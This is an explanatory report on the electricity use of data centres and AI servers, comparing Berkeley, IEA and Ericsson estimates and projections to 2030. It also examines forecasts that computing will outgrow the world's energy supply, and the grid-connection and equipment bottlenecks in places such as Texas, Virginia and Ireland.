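AI servers draw 20% of their rated power when idle. In the reference case, servers that train models have a utilisation of 80%. Servers that answer requests reach only 20% by 2030, because operators need enough of them for the busiest hours and many are lightly used at night. Training takes about 35% of AI server power in 2024 and 20% in 2030, so the average utilisation in 2030 is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20%, or 32%.

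The Berkeley model's 80% utilisation for training is higher than the roughly 40% at which Meta trained Llama 3.1 because the model counts a server as nearly fully used during a training run, even when its arithmetic circuits are waiting for data.

The last step multiplies the energy of all the computing equipment by PUE. The modelled PUE for buildings that house AI servers is 1.145 in 2024 and 1.136 in 2030. The average for all American data centres is higher, at 1.45 in 2024 and 1.36 in 2030, because many conventional servers are still in small, poorly cooled rooms.

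### A small example

Suppose a country buys 10,000 AI servers in 2025 and increases its purchases by 10,000 each year, reaching 60,000 in 2030. Each server has eight H100s and a rated power of 10.2 kW. If servers last five years, those bought in 2025 have been retired by 2030, and 20,000 + 30,000 + 40,000 + 50,000 + 60,000 = 200,000 are running.

If a busy server draws 80% of its rated power (8.16 kW) and an idle one draws 20% (2.04 kW), the average at 32% utilisation is 8.16 × 0.32 + 2.04 × 0.68 = 4.0 kW. This is close to what Smith and colleagues calculate for servers of this size. At that average, 200,000 servers use 7.0 TWh a year. A PUE of 1.14 brings the total to 8.0 TWh.

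The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Servers running in 2030 | Average power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 4.0 kW | 8.0 TWh |
| 15% fewer servers bought | 170,000 | 4.0 kW | 6.8 TWh |
| Lifetime of four years | 180,000 | 4.0 kW | 7.2 TWh |
| Idle power and inference utilisation both 30% | 200,000 | 5.1 kW | 10.2 TWh |
| Rated power all year | 200,000 | 10.2 kW | 20.4 TWh |

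People who multiply the number of chips sold by the power on the specification sheet get the figure in the last row, which overstates the example's energy use by a factor of 2.5.

### The American total in 2024 and 2030

Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Their reference case for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%. Of that, AI servers would use about 357 TWh, cooling and power conversion about 172, conventional servers about 68, and storage and networks the remaining 50 or so. Data centres would account for a third of the growth in American electricity demand over those six years.

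They then varied the assumptions that they had most reason to doubt:

| Scenario for 2030 | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 649 TWh | |
| 15% fewer accelerators of all kinds | 578 TWh | −11% |
| 15% more custom chips | 664 TWh | +2% |
| Accelerators last four years instead of five | 590 TWh | −9% |
| Idle power and inference utilisation both 30% | 782 TWh | +21% |
| All the low assumptions together | 521 TWh | −20% |
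| All the high assumptions together | 843 TWh | +30% |

The two combined cases also vary training utilisation, from 75% to 85%, and the upper one assumes accelerators last 5.5 years. The range of 521 to 843 TWh shows what happens if every doubtful input errs in the same direction, which is unlikely. It is not a confidence interval, and it leaves out other risks, such as a slump in AI investment. All the scenarios also assume that power is available, so no data centre stands empty for lack of a grid connection.

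A shorter lifetime lowers electricity use in this model because purchases are held constant, so fewer servers are running at any time. If operators bought more chips to replace worn-out ones, the effect would disappear. The evidence on lifetimes is thin and contradictory. An unnamed Google engineer said that data centre GPUs might last only one to three years, while Google has said that its eight-year-old TPUs are still fully used.

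The 2030 total depends most on how much power AI servers draw when few people are using them, which hardly anyone has measured. The 20% idle power comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and a hardware designer at a large chipmaker confirmed it. Other industry experts told the Berkeley team that it could be as high as 50% in commercial use, because operators turn off power-saving settings so that the servers respond faster. The highest value in any scenario is 30%. If the proportions in the worked example hold, idle power of 50% would by itself raise the 2030 total to roughly 900 TWh, above the published range.

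The low utilisation of inference servers is also based on the opinion of several experts, which the team had no measurements to check. At 20% utilisation, an inference server in the worked example would use as much energy idling as working. Google found that idle machines accounted for only 10% of the energy per prompt in its Gemini service. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Google counted only machines held in reserve and not the unused capacity of machines that are partly busy. Google's figure still suggests that the largest operators keep their machines busier than the reference case assumes, in which case the reference case is too low for them.

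IDC's model also counts each future high-end GPU as a number of current Nvidia B300s, on the grounds that power rises with the area of silicon. But Rubin has about the same area of compute silicon as the B300 and draws roughly 30% to 60% more power. If that is typical of later chips, the model underestimates how much power servers will draw from 2026 onwards.

One assumption instead raises the American estimate. IDC has no figures for where custom chips are installed, so the reference case assumes they are all in the United States, although Google, for example, rents out TPUs in Taiwan and the Netherlands. The scenario with 15% more custom chips adds 15 TWh, which implies that all custom chips use about 100 TWh. If a quarter of them were abroad, the American total would fall by 25 TWh, or 4%.

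### Why the figures for past years fell

The laboratory's previous report, from December 2024, estimated that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023. The new estimate is 192 TWh for 2024, up 14% from 2023, which implies a revised 2023 figure of about 168 TWh. The revision came from two changes to the inputs, not from metered electricity use.

IDC had lowered its count of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024. The Berkeley team had also lowered its estimate of how heavily inference servers are used. The earlier report assumed 40% utilisation, but industry experts told the team that the figure was probably close to that of ordinary company servers. In the team's model, utilisation of those servers rises from 10% in 2014 to 20% in 2030. If the rise is steady, it would be about 16% in 2024, and an eight-GPU server rated at 10.2 kW would average about 3.0 kW instead of 4.5 kW. The new report also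 includes custom AI chips that the old one left out, which offsets some of the reduction.

Despite its lower starting point, the new reference case has 464 TWh in 2028, in the middle of the 2024 report's range for that year, because it assumes faster growth in shipments. Forecasts of accelerator shipments have been unstable, though. IDC's latest figures for 2030 are as much as 50% below its earlier ones, partly because of counting in B300s and partly because of a real change of view. This history is a better guide to the reliability of the 649 TWh forecast than the range in the table.

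### The flat decade and its end

Data centres' worldwide electricity use barely grew between 2010 and 2018. Masanet and his colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Berkeley model, estimated that it rose 6%, from 194 to 205 TWh, while the number of compute instances (virtual machines and similar units of work) rose 6.5-fold. Energy use per instance therefore fell by about 20% a year. Data centres used about 1% of the world's electricity in both 2010 and 2018.

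They gave several reasons. A typical server's energy use per computation fell by a factor of four because processors improved and idle power fell. Storage drives needed about a ninth as much power per terabyte. Virtualisation, which lets one server act as many, raised the number of instances per server fivefold, so 6.5 times the work needed only about 1.3 times as many servers. Companies also moved work from their own server rooms to large cloud data centres, which used much less energy for cooling.

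The authors thought that the same trends could absorb one more doubling of computing with little extra electricity, but did not claim that they could absorb more. Some of the savings cannot continue indefinitely. A company can close a wasteful server room only once, a server that already runs many programs has less spare capacity to fill, and PUE cannot fall below 1.

Ericsson, the Swedish maker of network equipment, estimates in *Decrease in ICT’s carbon footprint slows down* that data centres' electricity use rose by 25 TWh in the decade to 2020 and by about 90 TWh in the next four years. According to Koomey, data centres' share of electricity use in the United States rose from about 2% in 2020 to 4.4% in 2023.

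AI servers are the main reason, since one of them can use more power than a dozen ordinary servers and virtualisation does little to reduce the number needed. But the number of conventional servers in the United States also grew by more than 60% between 2018 and 2024, after a period in which the number worldwide had hardly needed to grow. The American installed base rose from 16.3 million servers to 30.9 million over those six years, and only 4.2 million of the servers running in 2024 had accelerators. The growth in conventional servers would have ended the flat decade even without AI, though electricity use would have risen more slowly.

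### World figures and projections to 2030

In April 2026 the IEA estimated that data centres worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and expected them to use 950 TWh in 2030. In November 2026 the next World Energy Outlook, the IEA's main annual report, put the 2030 figure at roughly 1,000 TWh. Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026) gives this as the figure under the Stated Policies Scenario, which follows the policies governments have already set out. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) gives the same total. The two projections are rounded and differ by about 5%, which is too little to count as a change of view.

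Growth from 485 to 1,000 TWh by 2030 is 15.6% a year, slightly slower than in 2025. Consumption by AI-focused data centres is forecast to triple over the same period. According to the April report, the forecast is no higher despite booming investment because shortages of high-bandwidth memory, grid connections and electrical equipment limit the pace of construction before 2030. The outlook after that is less certain. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, from the agency's 2025 study, attributes almost half of the increase in data-centre consumption by 2030 to accelerated servers, about a fifth to conventional servers, another fifth to cooling and other building systems, and the rest to storage and networks.

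Announced construction gives a rough check on the projected increase. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports 93 large "AI factories" with a combined planned capacity of around 50 GW. If developers finished all of them and they drew half their capacity on average, they would use about 220 TWh a year, a little over 40% of the increase. Reaching the projection would also require much other construction, but not the completion of every announced giant site.

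World electricity consumption was 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres used 1.7% of it. The IEA forecasts 33,600 TWh for 2030, as reported in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, and the 1,000 TWh projected for data centres would be 3% of that. Data centres would account for about a tenth of the growth in world demand, compared with a third of the growth in US demand.

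### Do the American and world projections fit together?

The estimates do not fit together well. Smith and colleagues report that the IEA's 2025 study estimated American data centres would use about 430 TWh in 2030, a third less than their own estimate of 649 TWh. Both groups use much the same method, and the IEA's world total has hardly changed since that study. Subtracting each American figure from the world total gives the amount left for other countries.

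| | 2024 | 2030, with the IEA's American figure | 2030, with the Berkeley reference case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 192 TWh | 430 TWh | 649 TWh |
| World | 415 TWh | 950 TWh | 950 TWh |
| All other countries | 223 TWh | 520 TWh | 301 TWh |
| Yearly growth outside the United States | | 15% | 5% |

Growth of 5% a year outside the United States would be a sharp slowdown, even though China, the Gulf states, India and Europe are all building data centres. If the world total were 1,000 TWh, growth outside the United States would still be low, at 8% a year. The top of the Berkeley range, 843 TWh, would leave the other countries with less than half of what they use now. At least one of the projections must therefore be wrong.

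The IEA bases its forecast on how many servers manufacturers can deliver. Its central projection adds about 20 GW of AI servers a year worldwide by 2030. In the Berkeley model, 4.4 million accelerated servers are shipped to the United States alone in that year. At a rated power of at least 5 kW each, they total at least 22 GW.

Assuming that some of the custom chips go abroad closes only about a tenth of the 219 TWh gap. The age of the data may explain more, since the Berkeley team used shipment forecasts from December 2025 and the IEA's American figure dates from early 2025. But the IEA reviewed its world total in April 2026 and kept it almost unchanged, because it judged that bottlenecks would hold back the extra demand. The Berkeley report does not model such limits, so its 649 TWh is closer to the electricity American buyers would use if the chips arrived and the grid could connect them,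 while the IEA's 430 TWh allows for delays.

If the Berkeley figure is right for the United States and the IEA's figures are right for the rest of the world, data centres would use about 1,170 TWh worldwide in 2030, or 3.5% of the world's electricity instead of 3%. That difference hardly matters for the claim that computing is approaching the world's energy supply. The disagreement is serious for an American utility, because the IEA's 430 TWh is about 8% of the country's forecast electricity use and Berkeley's 649 TWh is about 12%.

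### The whole ICT sector

Data centres are the part of computing that is growing fastest, but most of the electricity goes elsewhere. Ericsson estimates that the whole ICT sector used nearly 1,100 TWh in 2024, about 4% of the world's electricity:

| Segment | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| User devices and connected objects | just over 400 TWh | just over 450 TWh |
| Fixed and mobile networks | just under 300 TWh | just over 300 TWh |
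| Data centres | about 220 TWh | about 310 TWh |
| Total | about 940 TWh | nearly 1,100 TWh |

User devices here include computers, monitors, phones, tablets and home routers. Connected objects include payment terminals, surveillance cameras and smart meters. The figures cover the electricity used to run the equipment and leave out the energy used to make it. The sector's share of world electricity use has stayed near 4% because total use has grown about as fast as the sector's.

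Ericsson's figure for data centres is about 100 TWh below the IEA's 415 TWh for the same year. Ericsson's definition covers every server, from a single small rack to the largest cloud site, along with the cooling, so the difference must come from the estimates themselves and not from a narrower definition. Ericsson's series has the same low base as the estimate by Masanet and his colleagues, with about 220 TWh in 2020 after their 205 TWh in 2018, and then grows by 9% a year. The IEA has put growth since 2017 at around 12% a year, which implies about 265 TWh in 2020. Nearly half of the gap therefore already existed in 2020, and the rest developed as AI servers arrived. Estimates that rely on company reports tend to reflect such growth late, because the reports come out a year or more afterwards and many operators publish none.

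The Berkeley estimate suggests that the IEA's world total is more accurate than Ericsson's. If American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, Ericsson's total would leave less than 120 TWh for China, Europe and every other country together, which seems too low. The IEA's total would put the United States at a more plausible 46% of the world's consumption.

Koomey estimates that all computing used about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024, including about 1.5% for data centres. World consumption was about 27,800 TWh, so 6% is nearly 1,700 TWh, almost 600 TWh more than Ericsson's total. His data centre share is about 415 TWh, which matches the IEA's figure and is about 100 TWh more than Ericsson's. The remaining 470 TWh or so of the difference must come from networks and devices, or from things that Ericsson leaves out.

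Koomey's 6% is most likely higher than Ericsson's 4% because it covers more equipment. Koomey uses the term "compute data centers" to distinguish ordinary data centres from those that mine cryptocurrency, so his figure probably includes mining, which is commonly estimated to use 100 to 200 TWh a year. Ericsson's list of devices does not include televisions, set-top boxes and game consoles, which use several hundred TWh a year and which studies of the ICT sector usually class as entertainment. Adding mining and these devices to Ericsson's total would be enough to close the gap. Neither percentage is wrong, but quoting 4% for one year and 6% for a later one would wrongly suggest that the share had risen by half.

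Koomey, who gives the larger total, also warns that people have overestimated the energy use of information technology for decades. Nvidia funded his guide *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025), and he lists AMD, Amazon and Microsoft among the funders of his other projects. His 6% estimate is still higher than the one from Ericsson, which sells to network operators.

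Ericsson forecasts that the whole sector will use a little over 1,200 TWh in 2030. It expects the recent fast growth in data centres to last through 2025 and then return to the earlier rate, though it adds that this depends on AI. If data centres alone reached the IEA's figure of 950 TWh, Ericsson's total would leave about 250 TWh for all the world's phones, computers, routers and mobile networks, which used more than 750 TWh in 2024.

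## Forecasts that computing will outgrow the world's energy supply

Data centres use 1.7% of the world's electricity, so any forecast that computing will need more energy than the world produces depends on decades of fast growth. The best-known forecast comes from the American chip industry, which gives the date as 2040.

### The chip industry's argument

The argument in the 2020 interim report by the Semiconductor Research Corporation and Semiconductor Industry Association has four steps:

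1. The world does more computing every year. The authors extrapolated from a 2011 study by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, who had estimated the capacity of the world's computers up to 2007.
2. Faster processors change more bits for each instruction. The number of instructions a processor executes has grown as roughly the two-thirds power of the number of bits it changes, so doubling the instructions takes 2.8 times as many bit changes.
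3. Each bit change takes less energy than it used to, but the saving is too small to offset the first two trends. The energy used by general-purpose computing therefore doubles about every three years.
4. The world's energy production grows by only about 2% a year.

Zhirnov (2021), the corporation's chief scientist, wrote in slides for a webinar on the plan (*New compute trajectories for energy efficiency*) that the growth of computing "may be not sustainable by 2040" because it would need more energy than the world is expected to produce.

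The plan proposes making computing more than a million times as efficient, mostly by changing the second step. If instructions grew in proportion to bit changes, a processor that changes 10<sup>19</sup> bits a second would execute about two million times as many instructions. Zhirnov cited the human brain as evidence that this is possible. By rough estimates from 1989 and 1998, the brain does hundreds of times more computing per bit than processors do. At the plan's growth rates, a millionfold gain would delay the crossing by about 65 years and a tenfold gain by 11. According to the plan, better computers would cost much less than dramatically increasing the world's energy supply.

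They did not expect computers to use up the world's energy, however. In their alternative scenario, market forces stop the growth of computing capacity first, and the energy use of computing levels off. Their warning is therefore mainly about an end to the growth of computing.

The committee that wrote the plan had more than 40 members. Most worked for chip companies such as Intel, Samsung, TSMC and Micron or for their suppliers, and a few came from Amazon and the US national laboratories. They meant the plan to guide policymakers and asked the government to triple its spending on semiconductor research. Energy was one of five problems they described, each with its own share of the requested funding.

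### Where the date of 2040 comes from

The date appeared before the plan did, in a report published by the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018) on a workshop it sponsored in March 2015. An appendix extrapolates the world's computing capacity to 2040, converts it into bit changes with a formula fitted to 39 processors, and multiplies by the energy of each change. To account for special-purpose chips, which would have 10,000 times the capacity of general-purpose ones by 2040, the appendix simply doubles the general-purpose total.

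They set the energy of a bit change at 10<sup>-14</sup> joules, the best that complete systems achieved at the time, and held it constant until 2040. Their result shows when computing would outgrow the energy supply if efficiency stopped improving in 2015. The same graph includes a line for 10<sup>-17</sup> joules, which they considered a practical lower limit, where computing uses a thousandth as much energy. By 2021, Zhirnov's slides gave the current figure as 10<sup>-16</sup> joules, a hundred times lower than in 2015, but the forecast date was still 2040. That date had reached the press years earlier, through the industry's 2015 technology roadmap and headlines such as Power Magazine's *Computers May Need More Power than the World Can Generate by 2040*.

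The plan's own growth rates give a later date. Zhirnov estimated that computing used about 10<sup>18</sup> joules in 2018, or roughly 300 TWh. The world produced about 600 times as much energy that year. If computing's use doubles every three years and production grows by 2% a year, the two become equal in about 2048.

The plan also projected that computing would involve nearly 10<sup>44</sup> bits in 2050. Zhirnov put the number of bit changes in 2018 at 10<sup>35</sup>. If energy use doubled every three years from 2018 to 2050, each bit change in 2050 would use about 1.6 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules, less than a hundredth of the Landauer limit. Ordinary computers cannot go below that limit, so the projected number of bits, the projected growth in energy use, or both must be wrong.

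### How the date depends on the growth rate

Anyone can calculate such a date from the current share and two growth rates:

years = ln(supply ÷ use) ÷ ln(growth factor of use ÷ growth factor of supply)

Growth of 17% a year means a growth factor of 1.17. In 2025 data centres used 485 TWh. The world's electricity consumption was 59 times as much, and its total energy production, including fuel for transport and heating, was about 370 times as much. The table shows when data centres would match each total if energy production grows by 2% a year and electricity consumption by 3% (2% in the row for the plan).

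| Growth in data centres' use | Equals all electricity | Equals all energy |
|---|---|---|
| 26% a year (the plan) | 2044 | 2053 |
| 17% a year (2025) | 2057 | 2068 |
| 12% a year (average since 2017) | 2074 | 2088 |
| 0.7% a year (2010–2018) | never | never |

None of these dates is a realistic forecast, since electricity would become unaffordable long before data centres bought all of it. They depend heavily on the growth rate, and lowering it from 17% to 12% delays the first crossing by 17 years. The starting point matters less. If the first row started from 6% of world electricity, Koomey's estimate for all computing, its date would come only about six years earlier.

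The formula contains no physical law and gives a date for anything that grows faster than its supply. The 2015 workshop report concluded by the same reasoning that data storage in 2040 would need about 100 times as much silicon as wafer makers could supply. The limits on CMOS efficiency affect the date only indirectly. If chips stopped becoming more efficient, computing's energy use would grow as fast as the amount of computing, until the cost slowed that growth.

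The industry has since changed its argument. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Grand Challenge RD Priorities for U.S. Government Semiconductor Investments* (2025) cites a projection that data centres will draw more than 160 GW worldwide by 2030, and warns of pressure on the grid and rising costs for AI companies. A constant draw of 160 GW would come to about 1,400 TWh a year, or about 4% of the electricity the world is expected to consume in 2030.

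### Earlier forecasts and what happened

In the 1999 Forbes article "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed that the internet used 8% of American electricity and all computers 13%, and that computers would use half within 10 to 20 years. Koomey and colleagues checked the figures in 2002 and found that the internet used about 1% and all computers about 3%. Data centres still used less than 5% of American electricity in 2024. A related claim that a wireless PalmPilot (a handheld organiser) used as much electricity as a refrigerator overstated its use by a factor of about 2,000.

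The forecasts of the late 1990s failed mainly because computers became much more efficient. The energy economist Severin Borenstein said that usage rose twentyfold while electricity consumption less than doubled (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated*, 2026). Electricity per unit of use therefore fell more than tenfold.

In 2015 Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, of Huawei's Swedish business, forecast how much of the world's electricity communication technology would use in 2030, counting devices, networks and data centres. Their expected case was about 21% and their worst case 51%. The sector's actual share in 2024 was between 4% and 6%, depending on what the estimate includes, so *By 2025 the IT industry could use 20% of all electricity produced*, an article published by the World Economic Forum, was far off. For data centres alone,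 Andrae and Edler expected about 3,000 TWh in 2030, three times the International Energy Agency's current forecast, but their best case of about 1,100 TWh now looks close.

In 2018, Lotfi Belkhir and Ahmed Elmeligi of McMaster University estimated that computing and communications caused 1% to 1.6% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2007. They warned that by 2040 the sector's emissions could exceed 14% of the 2016 world total. It is too early to judge this forecast, but Ericsson estimates that the sector's share of the world's electricity use has stayed near 4% in recent years.

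The Decadal Plan compared its own curve with both of these studies, which it described as independent data. It also included the estimate by Masanet and colleagues, who found that data centres' electricity use had risen by only 6% between 2010 and 2018. Doubling every three years would have raised it more than sixfold.

Koomey and Eric Masanet criticised such estimates in a 2021 article in the journal Joule on the pitfalls of assessing the internet's energy use. Koomey (2026) returned to the subject in August in *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*. He argued that many analysts assume electricity use must grow if data traffic, computing or investment grows. But people often underestimate how fast efficiency improves, especially once a new service is past its early growth. New services may also replace old ones or spread more slowly than expected. Koomey warned most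 strongly against extending a short-term trend far into the future.

The Decadal Plan avoids the first of these mistakes because it calculates the energy of each bit change, but it makes the last one by extending trends to 2050.

### Forecasts that proved too low

Forecasters who expected efficiency to keep demand flat have also been wrong. A 2016 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which Koomey and Masanet helped write, projected that American data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, little more than in 2014. The projection was close, but by 2024 the centres were using 192 TWh.

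Total electricity use in the United States has also started to grow faster. Koomey shows it grew by 0.3% a year from 2005 to 2023, by 2.1% in 2024 and by 2.4% in 2025. According to the Berkeley laboratory's latest figures, data centres used about 24 TWh more in 2024 than in 2023, a little over a quarter of the national increase. The growth is concentrated in a few places. Koomey found significant recent growth at only one of Ohio's four main utilities, and none at all in many states.

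Utilities now expect much more growth in demand. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) adds up their forecasts of how much summer peak demand will grow over the next five years. The total was 24 GW in the 2022 forecasts, 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025. Data centres account for about 90 GW of the 2025 total. If even half of the growth forecast in 2025 occurs, the 2022 forecast was far too low. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres will use between 9% and 17% of American electricity in 2030, a range 60% higher than in EPRI's previous scenarios.

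### The 2026 dispute over American demand

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, made the sharpest revisions. Even its December 2025 forecast was below those of Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and several others, according to Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025). BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) describes a further increase in July 2026. The table gives the firm's successive US forecasts, with the older ones calculated from the size of the revisions.

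| Forecast issued | Capacity in 2030 | Capacity in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | | about 78 GW |
| December 2025 | about 78 GW | 106 GW |
| July 2026 | 118 GW | 194 GW |

Between April and December 2025, one forecaster moved the date by which it expected data centres to reach a given capacity from 2035 to 2030. Data centres would use about a fifth of US electricity by 2035, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*.

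BloombergNEF revised its figures mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects since December. Its earlier forecasts had also been too low. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reports that installed capacity passed 47 GW at the end of 2025, 16% above the firm's forecast. Texas had 8.9 GW instead of the expected 7.4 GW.

Many of the new projects are risky. Companies that have never built a data centre announced 52 of the 100 largest, with a combined capacity of 87 GW. The median of the 100 is 8.7 times the size of its developer's largest completed project. BloombergNEF's analysts say this may cause delays, but not necessarily cancellations. Their separate forecast, based on expected sales of AI chips, implies 207 GW in the United States by 2033, 63 GW more than their main forecast. They think an energy shortage will prevent that much construction, though some of the chips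 could also go to other countries.

Other forecasters' estimates for 2030 span about 100 GW, twice the capacity that exists today, and S&P expects more than 180 GW. Even if 180 GW ran at full power all year, it would use less than 1,600 TWh, or under 5% of the electricity the world is expected to consume in 2030. The disagreement matters a great deal to American utilities, but it does not affect the conclusion about whether computing will soon outgrow the world's energy supply.

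Sceptics doubt that AI companies will earn enough to pay for the projected growth. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* calls that growth "insane", citing weak revenue, local opposition and the difficulty of building enough power plants. Opposition has had little effect on the total so far. A BloombergNEF analyst said that about 20 data centres had been cancelled in 2026, while many more were still going ahead.

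Koomey thinks the usual forecasts are probably at the high end of the plausible range. AI services now cost users much less than they cost to provide, and he expects demand to weaken as prices rise. He also expects savings from smaller models, specialised chips and shorter number formats, but lists AI agents as a cause of rising demand. He says nobody knows how much electricity AI will use even a few years from now, and recommends planning for a wide range of scenarios, including a decline. In March, he and GridLab, an electricity policy organisation, urged regulators to examine the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth (Koomey 2026, *New report out today*).

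### Duplicate connection requests

Some forecasts are too high because several utilities count the same data centre. A developer who wants one site may ask several utilities for a connection and build wherever power is available first. NARUC, the association of American state utility regulators, reports that the same proposal often appears in several states' queues. If every state built for it, there would be far too many power lines and power stations.

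Data centre requests in United States queues total more than 700 GW, about 15 times existing data centre capacity, according to Stanciuc's *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests* (2026). When AEP Ohio, a utility, imposed stricter requirements on applicants in 2025, its queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). Developers may still withdraw some of the remaining requests.

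Utilities already discount their queues when they make forecasts, but probably not enough. ACEEE, an American research group that promotes energy efficiency, cites an estimate by Grid Strategies that the data centre part of the utilities' combined forecast is about 25 GW too high, and should be 65 GW instead of 90 GW. The consultancy London Economics International (2025) also found a bias towards high forecasts, which it traced to the way developers do business. Koomey points out that utilities have reasons to accept high figures, since they earn money on what they build and consider a blackout worse than an unneeded power plant. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, lists the utilities' profit model among the obstacles to removing speculative projects.

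BloombergNEF's forecast could still be right even though the queues are inflated, because it counts projects that BloombergNEF considers likely to go ahead. James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, estimated that the queues may be three to five times too large, which would reduce the 700 GW to between 140 and 230 GW. BloombergNEF expects developers to add 71 GW by 2030 and 147 GW by 2035, so even the reduced queues would contain roughly enough projects.

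Forecasts of electricity demand cause harm when they are too high or too low. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, forecasters in the Pacific Northwest assumed that demand would keep growing by 7% a year, as it had for 20 years. The Washington Public Power Supply System began building five nuclear plants to meet it. Demand fell far short of the forecast, only one plant was finished, and in 1983 the organisation announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion of bonds. Some customers in the region are still paying for the unfinished reactors. In August 2020, a heat wave pushed demand in California above what planners had prepared for, and nearly half a million people lost power.

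The Bulletin's article recommends charging developers a deposit when they apply and making them pay for power they reserve but do not use. Speculative applicants would then drop out, and other customers would not have to pay for unused equipment. Ohio regulators have approved similar rules that require large customers to sign 12-year contracts before a utility invests in new substations or power lines for them. Google was the first company to accept the terms. Borenstein noted that a company with a large balance sheet can take on such a commitment more easily than a small developer.

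## Grid connections and generating capacity as limits

According to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), a data centre takes one to two years to build, but a grid connection takes five to ten in many places. A developer with enough money and a firm plan can therefore still wait years for electricity.

### How a data centre gets its power

The developer first applies to the local utility, stating the location and the most power the site will draw. Engineers then model the grid at its busiest hours with the new customer added. They check that no line or transformer would overload, even if another one failed, and list the equipment that needs upgrading. Each new customer uses up some of the spare capacity, so when one applicant withdraws, the engineers may have to redo the studies for those behind it. A queue forms when requests arrive faster than the engineers can study them.

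Once the developer has agreed to the terms and paid, the utility orders transformers and builds a substation and sometimes new lines. The region also needs enough power stations to meet the extra demand at its busiest hour. Some of these steps overlap, so the times in the table can't be added to get a total.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Building the data centre | 1–2 years |
| Grid study and transmission plan, Texas | over 1 year |
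| Delivery of transformers | 2–3 years |
| Whole connection, Virginia | 4–7 years |
| Whole connection, many other places | 5–10 years |
| Delivery of a gas turbine | about 5 years |

Utility Dive reports that the Virginia figure comes from Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT received 225 new requests for a process designed to handle 40 to 50 projects, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. It now studies projects in batches and plans the lines for each batch together. Regulators approved the change in June 2026, and ERCOT expects to publish the plan for the first batch in autumn 2027, after which the utilities still have to build the lines.

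### Why a small global load can overwhelm a region

Data centres use 1.7% of the world's electricity but as much as 20% to 30% in the regions where they cluster. Developers choose places with fast data links, nearby customers and tax breaks, so new sites tend to go up near old ones. The IEA found that over half of the capacity under construction or announced worldwide is in existing clusters. These regions can use spare power from elsewhere only if there are lines to carry it.

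Ireland's data centres used about 7.7 TWh in 2025, less than 0.03% of the world's electricity. That was 23% of the country's metered consumption, up from 5% in 2015, according to its statistics office, the CSO (2026). Homes in towns and cities used 18%. The data centres drew about 870 MW on average, less than the 1,037 MW that the computers at Amazon's New Carlisle site can draw. Their consumption grew by 31% in 2022 but by 10% a year in 2024 and 2025, according to the CSO's quarterly figures.

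Northern Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. They drew 4 GW from Dominion's network at the system's 2025 peak, more than the next five American markets combined, according to a letter from the company's Blackwell (2026) to the regional grid operator. Dominion's chief executive told S&P Global that data centres made up 27% of its Virginia demand and that it had connected about 1 GW of them a year for three years. *Dominion Energy Secures Over 5GW of New Contracted Data Center Capacity* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that Dominion's contracts for future data centres exceeded 48 GW in December 2025 and grew by over 5 GW in the following months. Connecting them all at 1 GW a year would take more than 50 years. Dominion expects to connect over 25 GW by 2031, which would require about four times its recent pace.

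Texas has the longest list of requests from large electricity users to connect to the grid. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) puts the total at more than 438 GW, nearly 90% of it from data centres. The most power the grid has ever delivered at once is 85.5 GW. Requests totalled 63 GW at the end of 2024, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. The state added about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025.

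Most of these projects will never be built. ERCOT's preliminary forecast for 2032 includes over 250 GW of demand from large customers, while the IEA's latest projection is that all the world's data centres will draw an average of about 114 GW in 2030. Many requests are duplicates or speculative, but engineers have to study them before they can tell which are serious.

Electricity prices suggest that the strain differs between Texas and Virginia. In March 2026, Texas contracts for delivery up to 2030 traded at fairly flat prices, so traders expected supply to keep up with demand. In the regional market that includes Virginia, utilities pay generators in advance to be available, and the price for this reached its legal maximum in the two latest auctions. The market's independent monitor named expected data centre demand as a key cause, though changes to the auction rules also contributed.

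### Shortages of equipment and chips

Transformers and turbines are scarce partly because other customers want them too. According to the IEA, gas turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, to their highest level in 25 years. American buyers ordered about 54 GW, of which roughly 10% was to power data centres directly. Another 24 GW was for states with many data centres or fast growth in them. Buyers elsewhere placed nearly 60% of orders, which implies a world total of about 130 GW. The leading manufacturers can make only 50 to 60 GW a year, so they would need more than two years to fill one year's orders. Buyers have also started ordering early because they fear a longer wait, which lengthens the wait for everyone.

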